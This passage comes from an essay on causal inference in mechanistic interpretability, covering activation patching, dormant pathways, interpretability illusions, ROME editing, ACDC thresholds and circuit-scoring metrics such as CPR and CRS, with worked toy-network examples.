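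McDougall and colleagues report that the head improves the model's calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities more closely match how often its predictions are right. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so on a single run the head can be responsible for a lower probability but not for good calibration.

Copy suppression also means that an ordinary name mover affects the logit of "Mary" in two ways. It raises the logit directly, but this causes the negative heads to push the logit back down. If the name mover adds 3 and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1, removing it lowers the logit by only 2. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components. Almost all of that 39% arose because the negative heads had less to suppress, so this kind of self-repair needs no backup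 that copies the name.

The same mechanism probably gives head 7 a small helping path. Because head 7 lowers the score of "Mary", the other negative head, in layer 11, has less to suppress. If any helping path were enough for responsibility, head 7 would be partly responsible for "Mary" because it lowered that score before the layer 11 head acted. That seems a good reason to require a substantial effect, particularly since most of head 7's influence on prediction error goes directly to the logits.

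### The boulder and the ducking hiker

Lewis's solution to the golf ball assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. An example from Ned Hall suggests that this isn't always true. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and given the boulder, he would not have survived without ducking. But he would also have survived if there had been no boulder, and it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

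The boulder's fall endangers the hiker but also prompts him to duck, which saves him. If the model includes only the fall, the duck and the survival, Hitchcock's theory gives the ordinary verdict that the fall didn't cause the survival, because no route is active. The verdict changes if we add the boulder's position one metre from the hiker's head. If we hold the boulder there but suppose that it never fell, the hiker sees nothing, doesn't duck and dies, so the route through ducking is now active. Hitchcock replies that a boulder appearing in mid-air without having fallen is too far-fetched to belong in the model.

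That reply is weaker for networks, because researchers routinely keep a downstream activation in place while removing its source. Suppose a component disturbs the residual stream in a way that would prevent B, but also switches on a repair head that cancels the disturbance. The table compares this case with the earlier preemption case, in which head 1 keeps a backup switched off.

| Experiment | Preemption | Disturbance and repair |
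|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Head 1 on, backup off: B occurs | Disturbance present, repair on: B occurs |
| Remove the component | Head 1 off, backup on: B occurs | No disturbance, repair off: B occurs |
| Remove it, but hold the backup or disturbance at its actual value | Both heads off: no B | Disturbance present, repair off: no B |
| Keep it, but set the backup or disturbance as if it were gone | Both heads on: B occurs | No disturbance, repair on: B occurs |

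The results match in every row, but head 1 produced B, while the disturbing component only fixed a problem it had caused. *How Effects Depend on Their Causes* describes the same difficulty for theories of causation in general, where those that handle preemption well have problems with failures of transitivity. As with the railway switch, a researcher has to check what each component contributes, for example whether head 1 adds to the logit of B and the repair head only subtracts the disturbance.

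Even with only one path, A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left. The bite changes which hand he uses, but the bomb explodes either way. Similarly, one component may change a later head's activation in a direction that has no effect on the next layer.

Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will usually not be transitive, meaning that C may not depend on A even if C depends on B and B depends on A. He cites two conditions from Halpern that together would guarantee transitivity: A can bring about every possible value of B, and every path from A to C passes through B. A single neuron can rarely bring about every possible value of another, because many other neurons also feed into it. There is also usually more than one path between two neurons.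 With 3,072 neurons per layer, there are 3,072 single-neuron paths across one intervening layer and about 9.4 million across two. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer would be a suitable bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

His main example is Pythia 70M's circuit for continuing a numbered list. The search aimed at the final output had found nothing leading into the layer 3 succession feature. When he searched from that feature instead, he found the number detectors and a parallel chain of features for punctuation. Features in the first layer respond to all commas, some in the next layer respond only to commas within lists of numbers, and some in the layer after that respond to both the commas and the items in such lists. The inputs to the succession feature also showed that it responds mainly to numerical sequences, although the original analysis had treated it as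 a general mechanism for ordered lists.

However, the gap in the original circuit doesn't clearly show that transitivity fails, because a threshold could produce the same gap even if dependence carries through the whole chain. If a comma feature in a linear network supplies 30% of the succession feature's activation, and the succession feature supplies 30% of the logit difference, then the comma feature supplies 9% of the logit difference. With a 10% threshold for responsibility, the comma feature is responsible for the succession feature's activation, and the succession feature is responsible for the "4" that the model writes, but the comma feature is not responsible for the "4".

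## Can an intervention raise the probability through a component that was not responsible?

Cases like the deflected golf ball concern whether a cause must raise the probability of its effect. The converse question is whether raising the probability is enough. A component can pass the test p1 − p0 > t without having produced the behaviour, either because something else produced it or because the patch created an effect that does not occur in ordinary runs.

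### Two spells

Peter Menzies raised the first problem for Lewis's theory in 1989, and Jonathan Schaffer gave a simple example in 2000. Merlin's spell has a 50% chance of turning both the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana's spell has an independent 50% chance of turning both the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen stays human. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 50% to 75%, but it must have failed, because it would have changed the queen too.

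Requiring a larger rise in probability doesn't help. If Merlin's spell had only a 1% chance of working, Morgana's would have raised the prince's chance of being transformed about fiftyfold, and it would still have failed whenever the queen stayed human. Testing each step in a chain doesn't help either, because Lewis used chains only to add causes, not to rule them out. We can tell which spell worked by looking at the queen, so Lewis's reply to other critics, that no hidden fact settles what the cause was, doesn't apply here.

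Menzies responded by requiring an unbroken process from cause to effect. Schaffer later proposed that a cause must raise the probability of the process that actually led to the effect.

A language model can produce a similar case when a behaviour covers several wordings. Suppose that without a certain component, a refusal beginning "I can't" has a probability of 0.30 and one beginning "I'm sorry" has 0.10. The component adds 1.39 to the logit of "I'm sorry", which multiplies its odds against every other opening by four. The probability of "I'm sorry" rises to 0.31 and that of "I can't" falls to 0.23, so the total for refusals rises from 0.40 to 0.54. If the model then samples "I can't", the component has raised the probability of a refusal but lowered the probability of the one that occurred. With the same sampling noise, the model would still have written "I can't" if we had removed the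 component. We can avoid crediting the component with this refusal by applying the criterion to the wording that appeared as well as to refusals in general.

### Producing a behaviour and having produced it

Steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, supports the claim that setting a component to some value would produce B. It does not support the claim that the component's actual value produced B on this run, although the two claims are easy to confuse.

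Suppose that adding a "refusal" vector to the residual stream raises the probability of refusing harmless requests from 0.02 to 0.90. Without the added vector, the model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.95. When a researcher sets the activation along the vector's direction to its value on a harmless request, that probability falls only to 0.94. Adding the vector can therefore make the model refuse harmless requests, even though the direction contributed almost nothing to its refusal of the dangerous one.

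Steering may also set a component to values far from any it normally takes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. A component that produces B only at such values is still a cause in Woodward's sense, but it is not responsible for any ordinary output.

Noising tests whether the component's actual value mattered, but it can also mislead, because the result depends on the state the patch puts the network in.

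### Activations that no prompt produces

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which represents no day. If a researcher replaces the activation for "Tuesday" with this average, later layers receive an input that no prompt would produce.

A replacement taken from a real run can still produce an unnatural activation, as Grant and colleagues prove with a simple case. Suppose all the natural activations for some class lie within a disc of radius r, with one at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, some combination of natural values will be unnatural.

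Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations from sparse features, and patching a learned subspace. Each method produced activations that differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods. For example, if the next layer multiplies the unnatural part by zero, that layer's output is unaffected.

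Unnatural activations are harmful when they switch on a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, a researcher takes a B state and adds the average A state minus the average B state.

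| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works on both B states, but on the first only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who saw only the outputs would think the difference vector had recreated the network's usual way of recognising A.

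Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest point in the region between natural states. Here that point is the average of the two A states for both rows, and the switch to A disappears. They take this as evidence that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. However, no input produces this average, and the network classifies it as B even though it classifies both of the averaged states as A. The centre of the circle of days also lies between natural states. An activation can therefore lie within the region that natural states span without being natural.

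An unnatural activation can also have no visible effect on the prompts a researcher tests but change the output on others. In an extended version of the same network, a third class, C, depends on unit 3 and on a number from the context. With the first altered B state, the network chooses A when that number is 0.5 and C when it is 0.9, although 0.9 would never produce C without the intervention. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and trying it in several contexts.

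### A dormant pathway

A patch can produce the expected output through a direction that ordinary inputs never use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply copies its input. Given a number x, it sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x) and calculates

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x.

Nothing reads unit 1. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, and unit 3 carries the number. Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching along a direction v (a vector of length 1) replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

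patched activation = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v,

where h is the original activation and h′ the one from the other run. Take v to be the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2.

| What we patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

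The last patch works as well as patching unit 3, although units 1 and 2 contribute nothing on any ordinary run. The two runs differ in unit 1, and patching along the halfway direction spreads that difference over both units. Unit 2 therefore takes the value 2 and adds 4 to the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like unit 1 causally disconnected and one like unit 2 dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. The model has to track which of the two names the sentence repeats, and the S-inhibition heads pass on whether that name came first or second. The researchers looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's output as a hypothesis predicts. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward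 network, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. They then patched from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, to try to make the model choose the repeated name.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
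| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A drop of 100% means that the model no longer favours either name on average. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward network, patching the learned direction nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Because this is noising, the learned direction would pass the test p1 − p0 > t at many thresholds, even though the layer as a whole did not support the right name.

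### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such results as facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

Their main argument concerns the test of removing a direction's disconnected part. In the copying network, the direction of unit 3 also has a disconnected part, because a change in unit 3 can cancel a change in unit 2. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. Unit 3 would therefore fail the test, even though it carries the number. The halfway direction keeps two fifths of its effect, so it does better than unit 3. These figures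 depend on leaving each remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale the vectors to length 1, both directions keep their full effect, so the test still doesn't single out unit 3.

That objection doesn't explain why patching the whole feed-forward network in GPT-2 failed. Wu and colleagues also question whether the learned direction succeeded. It switched only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 completes 91.6% of these sentences correctly, and they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the other name taking the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally share this task, so a consistent drop of nearly half is significant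 for one of them. The average logit difference on these sentences is about 3.5, so the drop is far larger than in the example.

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

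The remaining disagreement is about whether the feed-forward network does nothing here or contains two signals that cancel each other. If it contains cancelling signals, patching one direction could reveal a signal that patching the whole layer hides. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They also expect such directions in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of these layers contained cancelling signals.

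Wu and colleagues are right that the patch shows that changing this direction can shift GPT-2's answer. But the random-weights result makes the patch poor evidence that the direction helped to produce the model's ordinary answer.

### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains in general terms how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

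In the copying network, for example, patching along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 raises the output by 4. Patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, gives (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output by 4. Patching both units together does not change the output.

Training can find such parts without anyone looking for them. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the resulting directions tend to overshoot. In one small model judging film reviews, patching a single direction of the final residual stream, just before the logits, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state, which has the same effect as replacing the whole review. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. Across fourteen models, this change brought the effect at that location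 close to the effect of replacing the whole state.

They conclude that a larger learned effect is not by itself stronger evidence that a direction carries a concept. Even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole stream, at 140.7% against 123.6%. But a part with a larger effect than the whole could still have mattered on the original run, for example when two signals cancel, so the excess calls for further checks but does not settle whether the part was responsible.

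### Which variable did the patch change?

A patch can also change several things at once when the researcher's conclusion mentions only one. Suppose someone computes an "honesty" vector by subtracting a model's average activation on dishonest statements from its average on honest ones, and adding the vector makes the model admit more mistakes. If the honest statements were also more hesitant, the vector may have made the model hesitant, which may have caused the extra admissions. The researcher can know exactly which numbers changed without knowing whether they represent honesty.

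In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how this ambiguity can make a causal claim impossible to test. In an imagined dialogue, Sofia claims that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he finally gets the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation.

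Sofia's rule is circular, because an action counts as an intervention on B alone only if A behaves as she predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every causal model that fits the original observations passes every test, including a model in which B causes A. A researcher reasons like Sofia if they treat a steering vector as a pure change in honesty when the model behaves as expected, and as a contaminated one when it doesn't. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand which operations count as changing honesty, using evidence other than the predicted result. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several rules that avoid the circularity, but prove that none can have all the properties we might want.

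The forum post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* compares the problem to the epidemiological question of whether obesity causes death, which has no clear answer until we specify how someone's weight would change and over what period. The post recommends describing a concept such as helpfulness in plain language, using a language model to judge which texts show it, and having people check samples of those judgements. This would reveal whether an honesty vector also makes the text more hesitant, but not which property of the activation affected later layers.

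### Does editing confirm where a fact is?

The difference between being able to produce a behaviour and having produced it became important in research on factual knowledge. After causal tracing pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME to change facts the model stated, by making a small edit to the weights of one such layer. Because the edit worked where tracing had suggested, it seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact.

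In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning and found that tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing gave no sign that the fact was stored. They point out that many researchers had checked a proposed location by editing there, but that this does not show whether editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another location would be better.

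One explanation is that edits can use dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction of a feed-forward layer's neurons, particularly in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. They scored each intervention by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, where 1 means the model became certain of the new answer. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, every score fell below 0.001. An edit that relies on such a direction can therefore work whether or not the layer normally recalls the fact.

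According to *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, Wang and Veitch showed in 2025 that the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations can be as effective as edits at the locations suggested by tracing. Successfully editing a component is therefore poor evidence that it recalled the original fact.

This doesn't mean causal tracing was wrong, because editing shows where changing the weights can produce a new answer, not which activations produced the old one. A layer could supply a fact on ordinary runs and still be a bad place to edit, for instance because later layers supply the same fact again.

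### What the safeguards catch

Researchers have proposed several ways to guard against misleading patches, and we can test them on the copying network because we know how it works. The simplest is to patch in only values from ordinary runs, instead of zeros or averages. This avoids the centre of the circle of days. It doesn't exclude the halfway direction, because both activations in that patch came from ordinary runs and only their combination was unnatural.

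Requiring an effect in both directions doesn't exclude the halfway direction either. If we run the network on 5 and patch along that direction from a run on 1, the hidden units become (3, −2, 5) and the output falls to 1. The requirement would, however, exclude components that do matter in AND and OR gates.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing a learned direction with the whole state, but this works only if we choose the right whole. The halfway direction has an effect of 4, and we can see the problem when we compare it with units 1 and 2 together, which have no effect. We would miss the problem if we compared the direction with the whole hidden layer, which also has an effect of 4.

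Another approach is to train the intervention to keep activations natural. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should represent the same thing. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without making the patches less successful. In an artificial task, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced a measure of the mismatch between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. They caution that a smaller mismatch reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it. The penalty's targets may also be unnatural, because they are averages.

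Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about how a network works. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, maps its variables to parts of the network, and swaps the values of a variable between runs, as in the test of whether a hidden state holds the sum of two numbers. The score is the proportion of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. In the copying network, the hypotheses that the halfway direction holds x and that unit 3 holds x both get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues accept that a network can support several such descriptions. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Researchers therefore usually allow only linear mappings, which requires an assumption about how networks represent information.

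Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests more of the network. The researcher states a hypothesis about which parts matter and what each represents. The procedure then replaces every activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. The hypothesis passes the test if the model performs about as well as before.

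Suppose we use causal scrubbing to test the hypothesis that units 1 and 2 carry the number and unit 3 doesn't matter. On an input of 5, we keep the first two units and take unit 3 from a run on 1. The hidden units are then (5, 0, 1) and the output is 1, so the hypothesis fails. Causal scrubbing can also test hypotheses about directions. To test whether only the halfway direction matters, we keep its value from the run on 5 and take everything perpendicular to it from the run on 1. The hidden units are then (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, so this hypothesis passes.

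The two candidates differ in how much their units contribute to the output before anyone patches anything. On an input of 5, units 1 and 2 contribute nothing and unit 3 contributes all 5. But this difference depends on how we divide the hidden layer into units. Makelov and colleagues show that we can describe the same network with rotated axes, so that the halfway direction becomes one of the units and contributes the whole output on every ordinary run. They argue that real networks give a reason to prefer some divisions, because attention heads and feed-forward layers do different kinds of work. That supports treating a whole feed-forward layer as a unit, but it gives no reason to prefer one direction within the layer over another.

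## How are thresholds set in practice, and how certain are the verdicts?

Patching the chosen units gives a researcher an effect for each one, often thousands in total. She then needs a rule for deciding which units count as causes of the behaviour. The effects are usually averages over a limited set of prompts, so a unit can fall on the wrong side of a cut-off by chance.

### Removing one edge at a time

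The best-known automated rule is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), proposed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It treats the network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output into a later component. To remove an edge, the algorithm replaces the activation that the later component receives from the earlier one with the earlier one's activation on a corrupted prompt. The researcher chooses a threshold τ, and the search runs as follows.

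1. Start with the whole network.
2. Go to the output and remove one of the edges leading into it.
3. Run the prompts and measure the average KL divergence between the intact model's output distribution and that of the reduced network.
4. If the removal increased this divergence by less than τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the other edges into that point, then work backwards through the components to the input.

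The edges that remain are the circuit. Step 4 compares each removal with the already reduced network, so an edge's measured effect depends on which edges were removed before it. For example, suppose each of the fifty small components that add 0.1 to the logit difference in favour of "is" has one edge to the output, and removing that edge takes away the component's 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Edges removed | Edges kept | Probability of "is" in the circuit |
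|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0 | 50 | 0.924 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 40 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 0.076 |

The first removal adds 0.00036 to the divergence, the tenth adds 0.0099, and an eleventh would add 0.0114. With τ at 0.01, ACDC therefore discards ten components and keeps forty, whereas a search that tested each one against the intact network would keep none. The ten that ACDC discards are simply the ten it tested first. With τ at 0.1, it discards all fifty because no single removal adds that much, although together they add 2.1 to the divergence and reverse the model's preference.

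The threshold matters in real models too. For the sentence about John and Mary, a τ of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine of GPT-2 small's attention heads, all of them in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Lowering τ to 0.00398 gave a circuit with 443 of the model's 32,923 edges. The larger circuit included the negative name movers, but also many heads that nobody had linked to the task.

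A second case is a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Lowering τ from 0.095 to 0.005 enlarged the circuit from 34 edges to 258, out of 1,377. On average, the smaller circuit gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one, with a mean logit difference of −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the whole model. The larger circuit's mean difference was 0.58, so it separated the right name from the wrong ones more strongly than the whole model did.

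The researchers ran ACDC with many thresholds and scored how well it separated the edges of hand-made circuits from other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC scored 0.85 on this task using KL divergence, but only 0.46 using the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. They warn that the hand-made circuits probably include superfluous edges and lack important ones, so even a perfect score would not show that ACDC had found the causes.

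*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) interprets ACDC's threshold, τ, as a trade-off between a circuit's size and its accuracy, in which an edge stays if its marginal contribution exceeds τ. On this reading, a researcher can set τ to suit her purpose without claiming that the discarded edges had no influence.

### Cut-offs for features, and fixed numbers of heads

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use separate thresholds for nodes and edges. Most nodes are sparse features, and the rest represent the part of an activation that the features don't capture. They use gradients to estimate how much patching each node would change the difference between the log-probabilities of two verb forms. They average this estimate over the prompts and keep the node if the average's absolute value exceeds the threshold. They then filter the edges in the same way.

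In one case study, Pythia 70M has to choose a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Marks and colleagues set the node threshold at 0.1, which corresponds to a change of about 10% in the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities. They chose this fairly high value to limit the number of nodes they would have to label by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, where

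faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of whole model − score of empty circuit).

To score a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. By this measure, the circuit's 86 nodes recover about a fifth of the model's performance. The circuit diagram shows a plausible route from the subject to the verb, but it leaves out most of what supports the behaviour.

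Mueller, who pointed out that thresholds make the verdicts all-or-nothing again, also calls the thresholds arbitrary. Publishing the effect sizes partly answers this objection. Marks and colleagues, for instance, shade each group of nodes in their diagram by its total effect. But this helps only with nodes that passed the threshold. A feature with an effect of 0.099 is still left out, while one with 0.101 is included.

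A researcher can fix the number of components instead of setting a minimum effect. The ACDC paper compares its algorithm with an older pruning method that ranks heads by importance and keeps the top k. With this rule, the researcher doesn't have to decide how large an effect must be, but the method always returns k heads, whether the behaviour depends on two or on fifty. If fifty heads contribute equally and k is ten, the choice of which ten to keep is as arbitrary as the order in which ACDC tests its edges.

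### Scoring circuits of every size

A ranking doesn't have to be cut in one place. A researcher can build a circuit from the top 0.1% of components, another from the top 0.2%, and so on, and score the whole series. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a shared set of tests from 2025, does this at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the components. One of its two summaries is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the formula:

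CPR = Σ ½ × (p(i+1) − p(i)) × (F(i) + F(i+1)),

where p(i) is the proportion of components in the i-th circuit and F(i) is its faithfulness. The other summary is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the same curve and a horizontal line at 1. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness in MIB is based on the logit difference, which has no upper limit, so a circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer can score well above 1. Their own method led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and a circuit that only reproduced the model could not reach either figure.

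CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, because it measures size on a linear scale. The five smallest circuits, which contain at most 2% of the components, account for about 3% of the total weight. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, since faithfulness has to rise to 1 by the time the circuit includes the whole network.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues), which also introduced witness-integrated effects, proposes a circuit recognition score (CRS). The score caps faithfulness at 1 and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the same five circuits carry half the weight. The paper illustrates the difference with two rankings of components for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The other recovers nothing until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, and then its faithfulness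 rises above 1.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early recovery | Late recovery with overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late ranking does better on CPR and slightly better on CMD, while the early ranking does clearly better on CRS. Someone who wants to know where a behaviour is located has good reason to prefer CRS, because a circuit made of half the network barely narrows down the location. But the logarithmic scale is also a choice. It replaces a single cut-off with a set of weights for how much small circuits matter, and researchers who choose different weights can still disagree about which ranking is better.

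Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced CRS in the same paper as their own search method, but they do not appear to have designed it to favour that method. On the MIB tests, their circuits rank below those of Arora and colleagues on CRS for faithfulness. Their circuits score much better on CMD, where 1 − CMD adds up to 9.1 over twelve combinations of model and task, against 1.0 for the circuits of Arora and colleagues, which overshoot heavily.

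Arora and colleagues propose a logarithmic score called compactness. To avoid rewarding overshoot, they measure the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer. This again applies a yes-or-no test to each prompt, with the cut-off at a logit difference of zero, as in greedy decoding between two candidates.

### Damage to other tasks

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the network is corrupted. To measure how much the intact model depends on a circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the circuit itself and call the loss "kill":

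kill = (intact score − score with the circuit patched) / (intact score − score with all candidates patched).

A kill of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component. But a circuit can also get a high kill by containing components that the model needs for nearly everything. They therefore apply the same patch to other tasks and subtract the average damage there:

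net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

If removing a circuit lowers performance by 0.90 on subject-verb agreement and by an average of 0.95 on the other tasks, its net effect is −0.05, even though the 0.90 drop alone would pass almost any threshold.

This happened with EAP-IG, a method that estimates effects from gradients. When the researchers ranked heads by signed effect on Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net was negative on three of them. Its top-ranked heads also overlapped more across tasks. On average, the lists for two tasks shared 28% of their combined heads, compared with 12% when the researchers patched each head exactly. Much of the apparent success on one task therefore came from heads whose removal damages several tasks.

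The kill and net measures cover only attention heads. In GPT-2 small, patching the first feed-forward layer stops the model from doing any of the tasks tested, so including that layer would have made both measures useless. An early layer like this would pass any threshold on a single behaviour, but comparing tasks immediately shows that they all depend on it.

However, a component with a low net score may still have contributed to an output. A head that copies words from earlier in the prompt may help to complete names, lists and repeated phrases. Removing it would damage all three, so its net score would be low, but it could still have supplied "Mary" on this run. The net score measures how specific a circuit is to one task, which matters to someone who wants to disable a behaviour without side effects. It also depends on which other tasks the researcher includes.

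### The size of an effect and certainty about it

For the next token after one prompt, p1 − p0 is an exact number. Uncertainty arises when a researcher estimates an average effect from a sample of prompts. Suppose she patches a head on 84 prompts and finds that this raises the probability of the correct verb by 0.12 on average, with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error measures how much this average would typically vary between samples of 84 prompts. It equals the standard deviation of the individual effects, here about 0.275, divided by the square root of 84.

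If any rise counts, the threshold is 0 and the estimate is four standard errors above it. A head with no average effect would give a result this high only about once in 30,000 samples, so we can be almost certain that the average effect is positive.

If the threshold is 0.10, the estimate is 0.02 above it, or two thirds of a standard error. A head whose true average effect was exactly 0.10 would produce an estimate of 0.12 or more about a quarter of the time. A researcher with no prior reason to expect a particular value should be about 75% confident that the head passes. To be 95% confident with the same estimate, she would need a standard error of about 0.012, which takes roughly 510 prompts instead of 84.

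The table adds two other heads to show that size and certainty can vary separately. The percentages again assume no earlier evidence.

| Estimated rise | Standard error | Confidence that it exceeds 0 | Confidence that it exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.03 | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | Over 99.9% | Practically none |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 93% | 84% |

The head with an effect of 0.002 is certainly a cause if any rise is enough, but statistical significance doesn't make it an important one. The last head's effect is not significantly different from zero at the 95% level, yet it is more likely than the first head's to exceed 0.10. These percentages are credences about an average effect.

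A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level should expect about seven false positives even if no head has any effect. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each head has to pass at about 0.035%. The head with a rise of 0.12 would still pass against a threshold of 0, since its p-value is about 0.003%.

ACDC makes no such allowance. It compares the estimated average with τ, however noisy the estimate is. Its runs on the name-completion task used 50 sentences from a single template, and the finished circuit doesn't show which edges passed by a wide margin and which might have failed on another 50 sentences or on sentences with a different structure.

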